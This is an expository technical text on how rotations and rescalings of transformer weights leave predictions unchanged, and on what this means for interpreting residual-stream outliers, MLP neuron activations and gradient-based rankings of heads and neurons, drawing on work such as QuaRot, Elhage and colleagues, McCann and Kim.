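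In a model with LayerNorm, lengths and angles of hidden states are well defined only after subtracting the mean from each state. Adding 100 to every coordinate of every input embedding changes no prediction, because LayerNorm removes the shift, but it pushes the cosine similarity of any two raw hidden states close to 1. In models with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, one should measure lengths and angles before the gains are applied.

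### Rotation in use

Engineers rely on this freedom when they store models in fewer bits. As in the output head, one large value makes the rounding step coarse for its neighbours. With the same 4-bit scheme, the state (12, 1, −1, 0) has a step of 12/7, or about 1.71, so the 1 becomes 1.71 and the −1 becomes −1.71. A Hadamard matrix has entries that are all 1 or −1 and rows at right angles to each other. Multiplying the state by one such matrix and halving the result gives (6, 5, 7, 6). The length is unchanged, but the step is now 1, so rounding introduces no error.

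*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of Llama-2 models in this way before rounding weights and activations to 4 bits. In the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rotation removes conspicuous outliers from the inputs to the MLP. The 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on tasks given without examples. With 6 or 8 bits, plain round-to-nearest caused no loss. Mixing thousands of coordinates at random would have destroyed the model's computation if it had depended on the original axes.

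SliceGPT instead rotates the stream so that the axes follow the directions in which hidden states vary most, then deletes the axes with the least variance. This removed up to 25 per cent of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99 per cent of its accuracy. In such a model, coordinate 512 does have a definition, because SliceGPT assigns it to the direction with the 512th largest variance.

Later methods use the same invariance. *DartQuant* (2025) fits its rotation to the activation distribution, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses rotated hidden states for private inference.

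### Trained models have unusual axes anyway

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. If no axis were special, a large feature should spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a random direction has a typical component of 1/√1280, or about 0.03, on each. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why the outliers lie along coordinate axes.

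They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. Counting any absolute value above 6 as an outlier, they found 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers in a typical layer, over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For coordinates x₁ to x_d with a mean near zero it is

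kurtosis = (average of xᵢ⁴) / (average of xᵢ²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a randomly rotated vector look like draws from a normal distribution, so their kurtosis should also be about 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the others are 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers, the kurtosis is about 73. A random rotation lowers it to about 3 without changing the vector's length.

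The model behaved like this example, with a kurtosis far above 3 in the original axes and almost exactly 3 after one fixed random rotation. A kurtosis above 3 therefore shows that the stream has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are unusual. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because it can also occur when the features themselves follow a normal distribution.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes.

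They first suspected LayerNorm, the only part of the forward computation that treats the stream's axes differently. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single learned scale for all coordinates. The model trained equally well, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

The next possible cause was rounding error, since floating-point numbers lose precision when large and small values mix. Randomly rotating the trained RMSNorm model raised its test loss slightly on average from the original value of about 3.02 nats, but by much less than the loss varies between random seeds.

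The remaining possible cause of the outliers was rounding errors in the gradients during training. To test this, the researchers trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, all layers shared a single rotation, so they worked in common axes that differed from the stream's. In the other, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the axes the layers computed in. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers train in the same axes.

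### Adam and its axes

The remaining possible cause was the optimiser. Adam scales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps depend on the axes in which the software stores the weights. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the gradient for some vector of weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent takes a step along (3, 4). In rotated coordinates, the gradient and the step are both along (5, 0), which rotates back to (3, 4). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), because it divides each coordinate by its own size. In rotated coordinates its first step is along (1, 0), which rotates back to (0.6, 0.8), so two Adam runs that start from the same model move in different directions.

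A symmetry argument strengthens the suspicion that Adam makes some axes of the residual stream special. If the initial weights, the architecture and the optimiser all treat every direction of the stream alike, training is exactly as likely to produce a rotated copy of a model as the model itself, so no axis can be special on average. If some axes are special, some part of the process must break the symmetry, and Adam was the strongest candidate left. Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally because they had not trained a model without it.

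Other researchers later trained a model of 12 million parameters on children's stories, using both Adam and stochastic gradient descent for comparison. According to *S2D* (2026), which reviews this evidence, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with stochastic gradient descent. This is the most direct test of the explanation, but the model was very small.

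Newer optimisers allow tests at larger scales. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) describes Muon as the reference optimiser for the hidden matrices of small and medium transformers. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole, and rotating its input rotates its step in the same way. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After rounding to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Park and colleagues also gave RMSNorm a single scale and added a learned projection to the embeddings, so the comparison shows that training can avoid outliers but doesn't show that Muon alone is enough.

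Muon had a smaller effect in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared it with Adam on eight benchmarks and found that activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and practically the same on two. Fine-tuning starts with whatever preferred axes earlier training produced, and an optimiser that favours no axes does not necessarily remove them.

Adam is also not the only influence on how large the outliers become. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, kept AdamW and varied the normalisation. Every kind they tried produced outliers, and the highest kurtosis came from one with no learned parameters. They then removed the normalisation layers and kept training stable by other means. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis now peaked at around 20, far below its peak with LayerNorm,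 and the perplexity was the same, 13.9. (Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's squared value over many tokens, and its minimum is 1.)

This can be reconciled with Elhage and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm was not the cause, because an outlier's direction and size can have different causes. RMSNorm treats all directions alike, so it cannot explain why outliers lie on coordinate axes, but it can let one direction grow much larger than the others once something else has determined which one. Other design choices also seem to affect the size. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports outliers in the block inputs of conventionally scaled models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and none in models that use its own scaling of weights and learning rates, but it does not identify the mechanism. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds kurtosis two to three times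 lower on average in models with linear attention than in ordinary transformers.

There is good evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes is a main cause of the alignment, but how its steps lead to such extreme values is still not well understood.

### Reading an outlier coordinate

Rotating the residual stream changes Adam's next step even though it preserves the model's outputs. The proof that the axes are arbitrary is therefore consistent with the discovery that trained models have unusual ones. The training history produced these axes, but the model could compute the same function without them.

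If coordinate 512 of a model's residual stream has values 20 times larger than those of its neighbours, we can infer that something in training affected the stored axes differently, and we should expect rounding problems. The size alone doesn't show that the coordinate represents one concept, or that the model's predictions depend on it more than on other directions.

The observation remains true under rotation if we state it in terms of a direction instead of a coordinate. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of (3, 4) is its component along the vector (1, 0). The rotation turns this vector into (0.6, −0.8) and (3, 4) into (5, 0), and the component of (5, 0) along the rotated vector is still 3. The claim "hidden states have a large component along this vector" is therefore well defined, provided the vector rotates with the model.

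One can test whether a coordinate matters by replacing it with its average over many texts and comparing the log-probabilities. Setting it to zero is a worse test because RMSNorm divides by the length of the state, so removing an outlier makes all the other coordinates larger after normalization. For example, the state (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Setting its last coordinate to zero reduces the length to 5, which makes the other two coordinates 2.6 times as large after RMSNorm. The predictions could therefore change a great deal even if the outlier had the same value in every text and carried no information.

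Some researchers use the model's function, rather than its coordinate axes, to find special directions. Guda (2026) uses the output vector of the token that the model predicts, and finds it about 84 to 87 degrees away from the directions in which hidden states vary most. Rotation doesn't change this angle, because the output vectors rotate too. But adding the same vector to every output vector can change the angle, even though it changes no probability. The difference between two tokens' output vectors would be a safer reference. An angle this close to 90 degrees is also not very surprising, since two random directions in a stream with thousands of coordinates are usually within a degree or two of 90.

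### Aligning separately trained models

Nothing makes two training runs with different random seeds settle on the same axes. The rotation argument doesn't settle how they differ, because it covers only models that compute exactly the same function, and separately trained models never do. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the strong claim that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation.

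McCann tested this on a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which classifies sequences of brackets, and on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 stream coordinates. The alignment method, orthogonal Procrustes, starts by running both models on the same batch of text. With the centred hidden states of the two models as the rows of A and B, it finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

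‖AR − B‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

McCann checked the fit with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The score is the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia model to the others, the average score at different depths ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. After rotation, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

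The rotations were also large. For an orthogonal matrix with d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries)

and the diagonal sum of a random rotation is close to zero, so the expected distance from "no rotation" is √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The fitted matrices averaged 31.99, and their eigenvalues were spread like those of random rotations.

This is good evidence that coordinate 512 in one Pythia model does not correspond to coordinate 512 in another. It is weaker evidence that the two models contain the same features up to a rotation, because reconstruction is an easy test. On the two-layer model, the autoencoders also reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that matches only the covariances could therefore produce most of the recovery.

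A harder test is whether each dictionary entry becomes active on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which left much of the pattern unexplained. Aligning the weights of the two-layer models also failed. The mean squared difference in the worst matrix was still about 0.26 to 0.30, far above the 0.001 threshold McCann had set in advance.

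Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the claim. When each Pythia model had its own autoencoder, the decoder vectors of different models matched at intermediate layers with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, without any rotation. McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated axes. But encoders and decoders work in the same stream, so a random rotation would turn the decoder vectors too, and the best match for a vector among about 4,000 random ones in 512 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.2. Autoencoders that started from the same random decoder and changed little in training could match this closely for reasons unrelated to the language models. Comparing the trained autoencoders with untrained ones would test this.

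Random-looking rotations also do not rule out a privileged basis. If ten of the 512 axes in one model matched ten in the other exactly and the rest were random, the distance between R and the matrix that pairs up these axes would be about √(1024 − 20) = 31.7 instead of 32. That difference would be easy to miss in a test of the whole matrix.

McCann recommends rotating steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, before using them in another model. The evidence is that unrotated vectors had effects 1.8 to 10 times as large in other Pythia models as in the original one. This shows that skipping the rotation is risky, but not that rotated vectors work. The paper is a single-author preprint, and McCann lists tests on models above 10 billion parameters as still to be done.

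Independent evidence also supports using rotation to align models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) trained small image transformers from four random seeds and averaged their weights in pairs. Averaging two separately trained networks normally produces one that performs badly. The loss barrier is the rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. This barrier was zero after a learned alignment that included orthogonal maps of the residual stream, but 0.45 when the stream alignment could only reorder coordinates. This test is more demanding than reconstruction because the averaged network has to work as a whole.

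### Sizes at different depths

Rotation does not change the length of the hidden state, but rescaling does. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) argues that a network can compute the same function with any positive scale at each depth, so an increase in length across layers does not show that the model "amplifies" something in the later ones.

Suppose the state before a block is (3, 4) and the block adds (1, −4). The state after it is (4, 0), so the length falls from 5 to 4. If we multiply the whole state after the block by 10, it becomes (40, 0). Each later block first divides the state by its length, so it receives the same input as before. If each later block's update is also multiplied by 10, the state stays 10 times as large until the final normalisation removes the factor. The predictions are the same, but the length now rises from 5 to 40 across the first block.

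In general, let h be the state before a block, F its update and a the chosen scale before it. To change the scale to b after the block, the network computes

(b/a) × (ah + aF) = b(h + F)

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the residual stream from layer 20 onward, which changed no logit by more than 0.000014. The argument concerns a matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to a small change at an earlier layer. The matrix's average diagonal entry doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the formula predicts. Since rescaling the stream can change the size of this entry while barely changing the logits, its size cannot support claims about what the model does at each depth.

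Mazaheri states a limit to this objection. The factor b/a has to multiply the old state as well as the update, but a plain transformer passes the old state on without a multiplier. The rescaled network therefore computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. Within the plain architecture, one can only multiply the whole stream by a single number, which leaves the ratio of lengths at two depths unchanged. (BERT is an exception because it normalises the stream itself after each update.) So whether "the state is 1.5 times as long at layer 30 as at layer 10" is well defined depends on whether one compares only models with the same architecture or all networks with the same behaviour.

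Some quantities don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The table shows the example under the rotation R and the rescaling by 10. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the state before the block.

| Quantity | Original | Rotated | Rescaled after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 3 and 4 | 5 and 2.4 | 3 and 40 |
| Length of the state | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 40 |
| Cosine between the two states | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
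| Length of the update, before any rescaling, relative to the state it joins | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

To measure how much a block changes the residual stream, one can report the length of its update relative to the length of the state, or the angle by which the update turns the state.

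## Activation size and sign in MLP neurons

The residual stream can be rotated without changing any prediction, but the activations of an MLP can't, because the nonlinear function φ acts on each neuron's input separately. A rotation would mix these inputs in a way that no later matrix can undo. Neuron 512 is therefore a real unit of the network, unlike coordinate 512 of the residual stream. But the size of the neuron's activation can still be arbitrary, and in many recent models so can its sign.

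To see why rotation fails, take two ReLU neurons whose output vectors w₁ and w₂ point in different directions. Write (p₁, p₂) for the numbers that enter the two ReLUs. Suppose we apply the rotation R from the previous section, which turns them into (0.6p₁ + 0.8p₂, −0.8p₁ + 0.6p₂), and look for new output vectors w₁′ and w₂′ that restore the original output. Three inputs rule this out:

- For (−1, 0), the original neurons are both at zero and add nothing. The rotated numbers are (−0.6, 0.8), so the activations are 0 and 0.8, and w₂′ must be zero.
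- For (1, 0), the original neurons add w₁. The rotated activations are 0.6 and 0, so w₁′ must be w₁/0.6.
- For (0, 1), the original neurons add w₂. The rotated activations are 0.8 and 0.6, which add 0.8w₁′ + 0.6w₂′ = 1.33w₁. This points in the wrong direction.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ask which invertible matrices A have a matrix B such that φ(Ap) = Bφ(p) for every p, where φ can be any activation function. When such a B exists, a later layer can undo the change. If φ leaves its input unchanged, every A qualifies. For ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, and for the sigmoid function it can only reorder them. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, every permitted A is also a reordering combined with a separate factor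 for each neuron. A therefore cannot mix neurons when φ is ReLU, sigmoid or GELU.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image network. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

### What each type of neuron allows

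We can reorder neurons of any type without changing the MLP's update, because the update is a sum over neurons and each neuron keeps its own weights when it moves. A neuron's index, such as 512, is therefore only a label, and we can't use it to match neurons between models.

Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their neurons. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another through a layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At most depths, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent, but an unrestricted linear layer still did clearly better.

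Rescaling depends on φ. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the condition φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every positive c, which ReLU meets. If we multiply a neuron's input vector u by c and divide its output vector w by c, then

ReLU(x · cu) (w/c) = c ReLU(x · u) (w/c) = ReLU(x · u) w.

If the neuron has an input bias, it must also be multiplied by c.

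Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of 0.5 and the output vector (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. It adds (1.2, 1.6) to the residual stream. Rescaling with c = 10 raises the activation to 5 and shrinks the output vector to (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4, so the neuron still adds (1.2, 1.6). The tenfold increase in activation is therefore a change of units, like giving a table's length in centimetres instead of metres. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same effect for a whole layer, where each recorded activation can have its own factor.

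A negative c does not work for ReLU. With c = −1, an input of 0.5 becomes −0.5 and the activation drops to zero, so changing the output vector cannot restore the neuron's contribution. Whether a ReLU neuron is active on a text is therefore well defined, even though the scale of its activation is arbitrary.

Plain GELU, which GPT-2 and BERT use, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU(1) is 0.841 and GELU(2) is 1.954, so doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by about 2.32. This ratio is different at other inputs, so dividing the output vector by a constant cannot undo a doubling of the input vector. The same is true for any scaling factor except 1, and for the similar function SiLU, which is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both functions multiply z by a number s(z) that rises steadily from 0 to 1. If φ(cz) = kφ(z) for every z, then c s(cz) = k s(z) for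 every z except 0. As z approaches 0, both s(cz) and s(z) approach 1/2, so k must equal c. Then s(cz) = s(z) for every z except 0, which is possible only if c = 1.

Most newer language models, including the Llama family, use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two input vectors, g for the gate and u for the ungated branch. In the common SwiGLU version its activation is

n = SiLU(x · g) × (x · u).

The second factor is linear in u, so multiplying u by c multiplies the activation by c, and dividing the output vector w by c keeps their product the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves this for positive c, but the same algebra works for any nonzero c. Suppose the gate's factor is 0.5 and the ungated factor is 1, so the activation is 0.5, and the output vector is (2.4, 3.2). With c = −10, the activation becomes −5 and the output vector becomes (−0.24, −0.32), but their product is still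 (1.2, 1.6). The sign in a claim such as "this gated neuron is positive on French text" can therefore be interpreted only together with the neuron's output vector.

The gate does not have this freedom, because SiLU fixes the scale of its input, as GELU does. Here are the options in terms of the scales of measurement from the beginning.

| Neuron | Permitted factors for the activation | Type of scale | Example of a well-defined statement |
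|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any positive number | ratio | the activation is zero on this text |
| GELU | only 1 | absolute | the activation is 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | any number except zero | ratio, with an arbitrary sign | the activation has opposite signs on these two texts |

None of the three types of neuron has an arbitrary zero point. We could shift value vectors because attention weights sum to 1, but no choice of input weights adds the same constant to a neuron's activation on every text. Setting an activation to zero therefore removes the same contribution in every equivalent version of the neuron.

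### Comparing neurons and texts

A GELU neuron's activation is well defined, but it does not by itself determine how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. Suppose one GELU neuron has an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.4, and another has an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4. They are different neurons, but each adds a vector of length 2. Comparing how much two neurons of any type add requires the activation times the output vector, n w. Reordering or rescaling neurons does not change this product, and rotating the residual stream rotates the product with it.

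A list of the "most active neurons" on a text should rank them by the length of this product, |n| ‖w‖, because rescaling the neurons can change a ranking based on raw activations.

A single neuron's activations can also be compared across texts. Suppose a gated neuron has activations of 0.5, 1 and −0.25 on three texts. Rescaling with c = −10 changes them to −5, −10 and 2.5. In both versions, the second is twice the first and the third is minus half the first. The pattern across texts is therefore fixed up to one common factor, and its correlation with another neuron's pattern is fixed up to sign.

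The sign flip does, however, change the ranking of the texts. The second text has the highest activation in the original version and the lowest after the flip. Researchers often describe a neuron by reading the texts on which its activation is highest. For a gated neuron, those can be the texts with the lowest activation in an equivalent model, so researchers should read the texts at both ends of the ranking.

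### Rankings by gradient

Gradients of the loss have the same problem, because a gradient with respect to a weight depends on the weight's units. The gradient for a neuron's output vector w is n δ, where δ is the gradient that arrives at the residual stream from later layers. If c = 10 raises the activation from 0.5 to 5, the gradient for w also becomes ten times as large, while the gradient for u becomes a tenth as large.

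Suppose someone scores a neuron by the combined length S of both gradients. If a and b are the squared lengths of the gradients for w and u before the change, then

S² = ac² + b/c².

With a = b = 1, the score is 1.41 at c = 1 and 10.0 at c = 10. It has no upper limit, so rescaling can put any neuron at the top of such a ranking.

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Bum Jun Kim measured how much this matters in trained models. Most of the tests concern attention heads, where multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c has the same effect on gradients. This rescaling also works with RoPE, because a vector can be scaled and rotated in either order with the same result. Heads that share a key matrix must use the same factor, just as heads that share a value matrix must. Kim also rescaled value and output matrices in this way.

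The main tests cover 66 combinations of layer and matrix pair in four BERT-like models that classify sentences. Kim assigned the 12 heads of a layer rescaling factors between 0.125 and 10, checked that no predicted label changed, and ranked the heads by their gradients on 128 examples. The table compares the top three heads in each ranking before and after the rescaling.

| Score for a head | Median share of the top three that stayed | Range over 66 tests |
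|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.33 | 0 to 1 |
| Length of the gradient times length of the weights | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Length of the gradient after balancing the two matrices | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Change in the logits when the head's output is removed | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The second score works because rescaling multiplies the weights by a factor and divides their gradients by the same factor. Balancing means rescaling each pair of matrices to equal lengths before computing gradients, so that equivalent models start from the same scale. Both scores correct only for multiplication by a number, but queries and keys can also change in ways that mix their coordinates. The effect of removing a head's output stays the same under those changes too. An MLP neuron's activation cannot mix with those of other neurons, so this limitation matters less for MLP neurons.

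Kim then tested the MLPs of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU neurons. In each of three layers, Kim rescaled all 5,632 neurons by factors between 0.125 and 10. No predicted token changed, but in the median layer only 35 per cent of the 128 neurons with the largest gradients stayed in the top 128. This is still far more than the 2 per cent expected by chance, so raw gradients contain some information about the function. With balancing, the top 128 neurons were the same before and after rescaling.

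The choice of scale can determine whether a model still works after pruning, the removal of parts that seem unimportant. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked of 144 heads from a version of ELECTRA trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When Kim ranked the heads using the gradients of the original weights, accuracy fell from 95.18 per cent to 50.92 per cent, about the level of guessing. When Kim instead used the gradients of an equivalent model with rescaled queries and keys, accuracy fell only to 94.84 per cent. The two lists of removed heads had 18 in common, but the first included every head in the last layer, while the second left out two of them.

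The original weights gave the worse result here, so the scale that training happens to produce is not necessarily the best one to use. Kim notes that balancing makes the ranking stable, so that two equivalent models lose the same heads, but does not guarantee that these are the right heads to remove.

Rescaling factors from 0.125 to 10 are a stress test, because factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would have been enough to balance every head in eight published models. Factors from 0.5 to 2 can still matter. With these, on average 79 per cent of DistilBERT's top three heads stayed in the top three. On RoBERTa, they changed the accuracy after pruning by 17.9 percentage points on one task and by less than one point on another. The measurements in published models cover only attention heads, so they don't show how uneven the scales of individual MLP neurons are. Compression software also rescales weights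 on purpose, and a gradient ranking computed afterwards depends on how it rescaled them.

Another common score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient with respect to that activation:

n × (w · δ).

Rescaling by c multiplies n by c and divides w by c, so the product nw stays the same, even when c is negative. This product estimates how much the loss would fall if the activation were set to zero, but the estimate can be poor because removing a neuron is not a small change.

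### Whether a neuron stands for one concept

The nonlinearity prevents any reparametrization from mixing a neuron with other neurons, but the neuron still may not represent a single concept. Suppose a neuron's input weight vector is (1, 1), texts about France give the hidden state (1, 0), and texts about tennis give (0, 1). The neuron's activation is 1 on both, so it would be wrong to call it "the France neuron".

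There is some evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units of an image network matched a labelled concept, such as an object or a texture, and then rotated the axes. Rotation reduced the number of matches when a ReLU followed the layer, but not in two networks without a nonlinearity at that point, a modified version of the first network and a different architecture. This supports a connection between nonlinearities and interpretable axes in image models. But the experiment compared neurons only with random directions, and a neuron could match a concept better than a random direction does and still respond to several concepts.

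Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate such concepts using only a neuron's weights. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies a weight vector by the output head, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores have high kurtosis if a few tokens have much larger scores than the rest, and Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign of a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, the typical vector that earlier research had linked to one concept had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons in the same layers.

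ROTATE searches for a new vector v near the neuron's weight vector w by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term favours a few dominant tokens, λ sets its strength, and the remaining terms keep v close to w. The method then hides the tokens that dominated, so that the next search finds something else, and repeats this 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. The rotation turns one weight vector within residual stream space for analysis. It does not mix neurons or change the model.

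Rescaling a neuron or flipping its sign does not change the kurtosis or the cosine, provided v changes with w. Shifting the output head does not change them either, because a shift common to all tokens does not affect kurtosis. Multiplying the normalisation gains into the weights first can still change the channels, because it changes the direction of an input vector.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They assigned each text that strongly activated a neuron to the channel that best matched the hidden state, and then removed one channel from the gate's input vector:

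w_new = w − (w · v) v.

In the France and tennis example, removing v = (1, 0) from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), so the activation falls to 0 on France and stays at 1 on tennis. In the real neurons, removing a channel similarly brought activations close to zero on the texts assigned to it but hardly changed them on other texts.

Part of this contrast arises because the assigned texts have hidden states with a large component along v, so removing v must affect them more than most. But removing v reduced the activation on these texts almost to zero, which would not have happened if the rest of the weight vector had also been a major cause of it. This is good evidence that one neuron can be active for several separable reasons.

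In a different test, a language model wrote texts to match a channel's description, along with unrelated texts. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In the two Llama layers, 71 and 58 per cent of ROTATE's channels passed, compared with 46 and 47 per cent in the two Gemma layers. The best rival method, which used features from sparse autoencoders, had pass rates of 49, 46, 34 and 37 per cent. ROTATE did better in all four layers, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed, so it does not split every neuron into clean concepts.

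### Dividing by a neuron's own maximum

Dividing each activation by the neuron's largest activation on a collection of texts is a simple way to remove the units. If a ReLU neuron has an activation of 0.5 and a maximum of 2, its relative activation is 25 per cent. Rescaling by 10 turns these numbers into 5 and 20, but the relative activation is still 25 per cent.

Gated neurons need more care because their sign is arbitrary. In the example with activations 0.5, 1 and −0.25, dividing by the highest value changes nothing. Rescaling by −10 turns the activations into −5, −10 and 2.5, and dividing these by the highest value gives −2, −4 and 1. Dividing by the activation furthest from zero, including its sign, solves this because it gives 0.5, 1 and −0.25 in both versions.

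An activation expressed as a percentage of the neuron's maximum still depends on the texts used to find that maximum. If a ReLU neuron's maximum is 2 on news articles but 10 on a collection that also includes computer code, an activation of 0.5 is 25 per cent of the first maximum and 5 per cent of the second, although neither the model nor the text that produced the activation has changed. One unusual token can set the maximum for the whole collection. Averages and standard deviations are less sensitive to a single token, but they also change with the collection.

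Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations have a similar weakness. Avrahamy and colleagues compared them with descriptions from ROTATE, which combines a neuron's vocabulary channels, for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model judged which description better explained why a neuron was active on a given text. On the 100 texts with the highest activations, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that used the top texts and the neuron's token scores. ROTATE's lead over that method was larger on texts ranked 100 to 500 and on a different collection of web pages. Against another method based on top texts, ROTATE won 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons on texts ranked 100 to 500. The strongest activations therefore seem to give an incomplete picture of why a neuron is active, even on the texts ranked just below them.

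A relative activation is well defined if the report names the collection of texts, and it helps show whether a particular text is unusual for a particular neuron. It can't show which of two neurons matters more. Both may be at 100 per cent of their maximum while one adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream and the other adds one of length 0.02. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector shows this difference and doesn't require a collection of texts.
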